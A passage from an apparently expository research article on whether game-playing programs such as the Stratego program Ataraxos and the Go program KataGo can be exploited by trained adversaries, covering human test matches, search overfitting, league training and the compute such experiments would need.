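These conditions make the match a better test of exploitability than most contests between people and programs. Niemeijer also played 100 games of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. The program won the first 50 games 26–21 with 3 draws, playing without search. With search, it won the second 50 games 31–14 with 5 draws, although he had already learned its habits and both versions placed their pieces the same way. Search could explain the improvement, but there is no sign that he had found a reliable way to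 exploit the program.

However, Sokota's team did not report training an adversary against Ataraxos. A person who plays 20 games, or even 100, can test only a few ideas. Go professionals had years to study superhuman programs before the cyclic adversary appeared, and strong amateurs could use its attack once they had seen it. Ataraxos could have a similar weakness that nobody has yet had a good way to find.

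One of the team's experiments shows how habits from self-play can lead a search to worse moves. The search in Ataraxos models both sides as continuing to play the way its network does, and a penalty keeps the moves it chooses close to the network's. Without this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached with no search. The researchers say the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

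Training an attack on Ataraxos would be affordable. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, and its code is public. The cyclic adversary used 14% as much compute as KataGo, and at that ratio an attack on Ataraxos would cost about $1,100. DeepNash can no longer serve as a comparison because its code no longer works, according to what DeepMind told Sokota's team.

### No comparable test in Go

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a Go program of KataGo's strength by fictitious play, PSRO, a league or DeepNash-style regularisation, and then trained new adversaries against it. Tseng's team came closest with iterated adversarial training, which added games against a series of frozen adversaries. The final victim still lost 42% of its games to a new adversary at 65,536 visits. But this program had already completed its ordinary self-play training, and most of its later games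 were also against itself. A league that included exploiters from the start might prevent the network from learning its faulty way of judging loops.

Results from the other games cannot fill this gap. Nearly all of them come from games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, where averaging past policies or adding randomness helps by making a player less predictable. KataGo's problem is a misjudgment, and averaging several versions of KataGo would not help if they all made the same one.

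New opponents could teach a Go program to defend its loops, but only if some of them attacked those loops. An exploiter that started as a copy of KataGo might never learn to do that. A league for Go would probably need exploiters that start from random parameters, as the cyclic adversary did, and would have to keep training new ones as the main program improved.

The compute required helps explain why nobody has tried Czempin and Gleave's method at full scale. With 80 opponents, it would take 81 times the compute of ordinary training, or about 1.3 million GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, based on the lower estimate for the 2022 KataGo network. Using two opponents would reduce that to about 48,000 GPU-days, but both might share KataGo's blind spot.

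Training against a league also complicates search. A program that searches with its own network would often mispredict an exploiter's moves, so the search could keep recommending moves that work only against a copy of the program. Designers could make the search model the current opponent instead, but the program might then learn a separate answer to each member of the league rather than a sound way to play against all of them.

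If a league-trained Go program withstood new attacks, that would not by itself show that self-play had caused the weakness, because the program's league opponents would also have filled its training games with loops. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give a self-play program the positions that arose in the league and find that it was still easier to exploit than the league-trained program.
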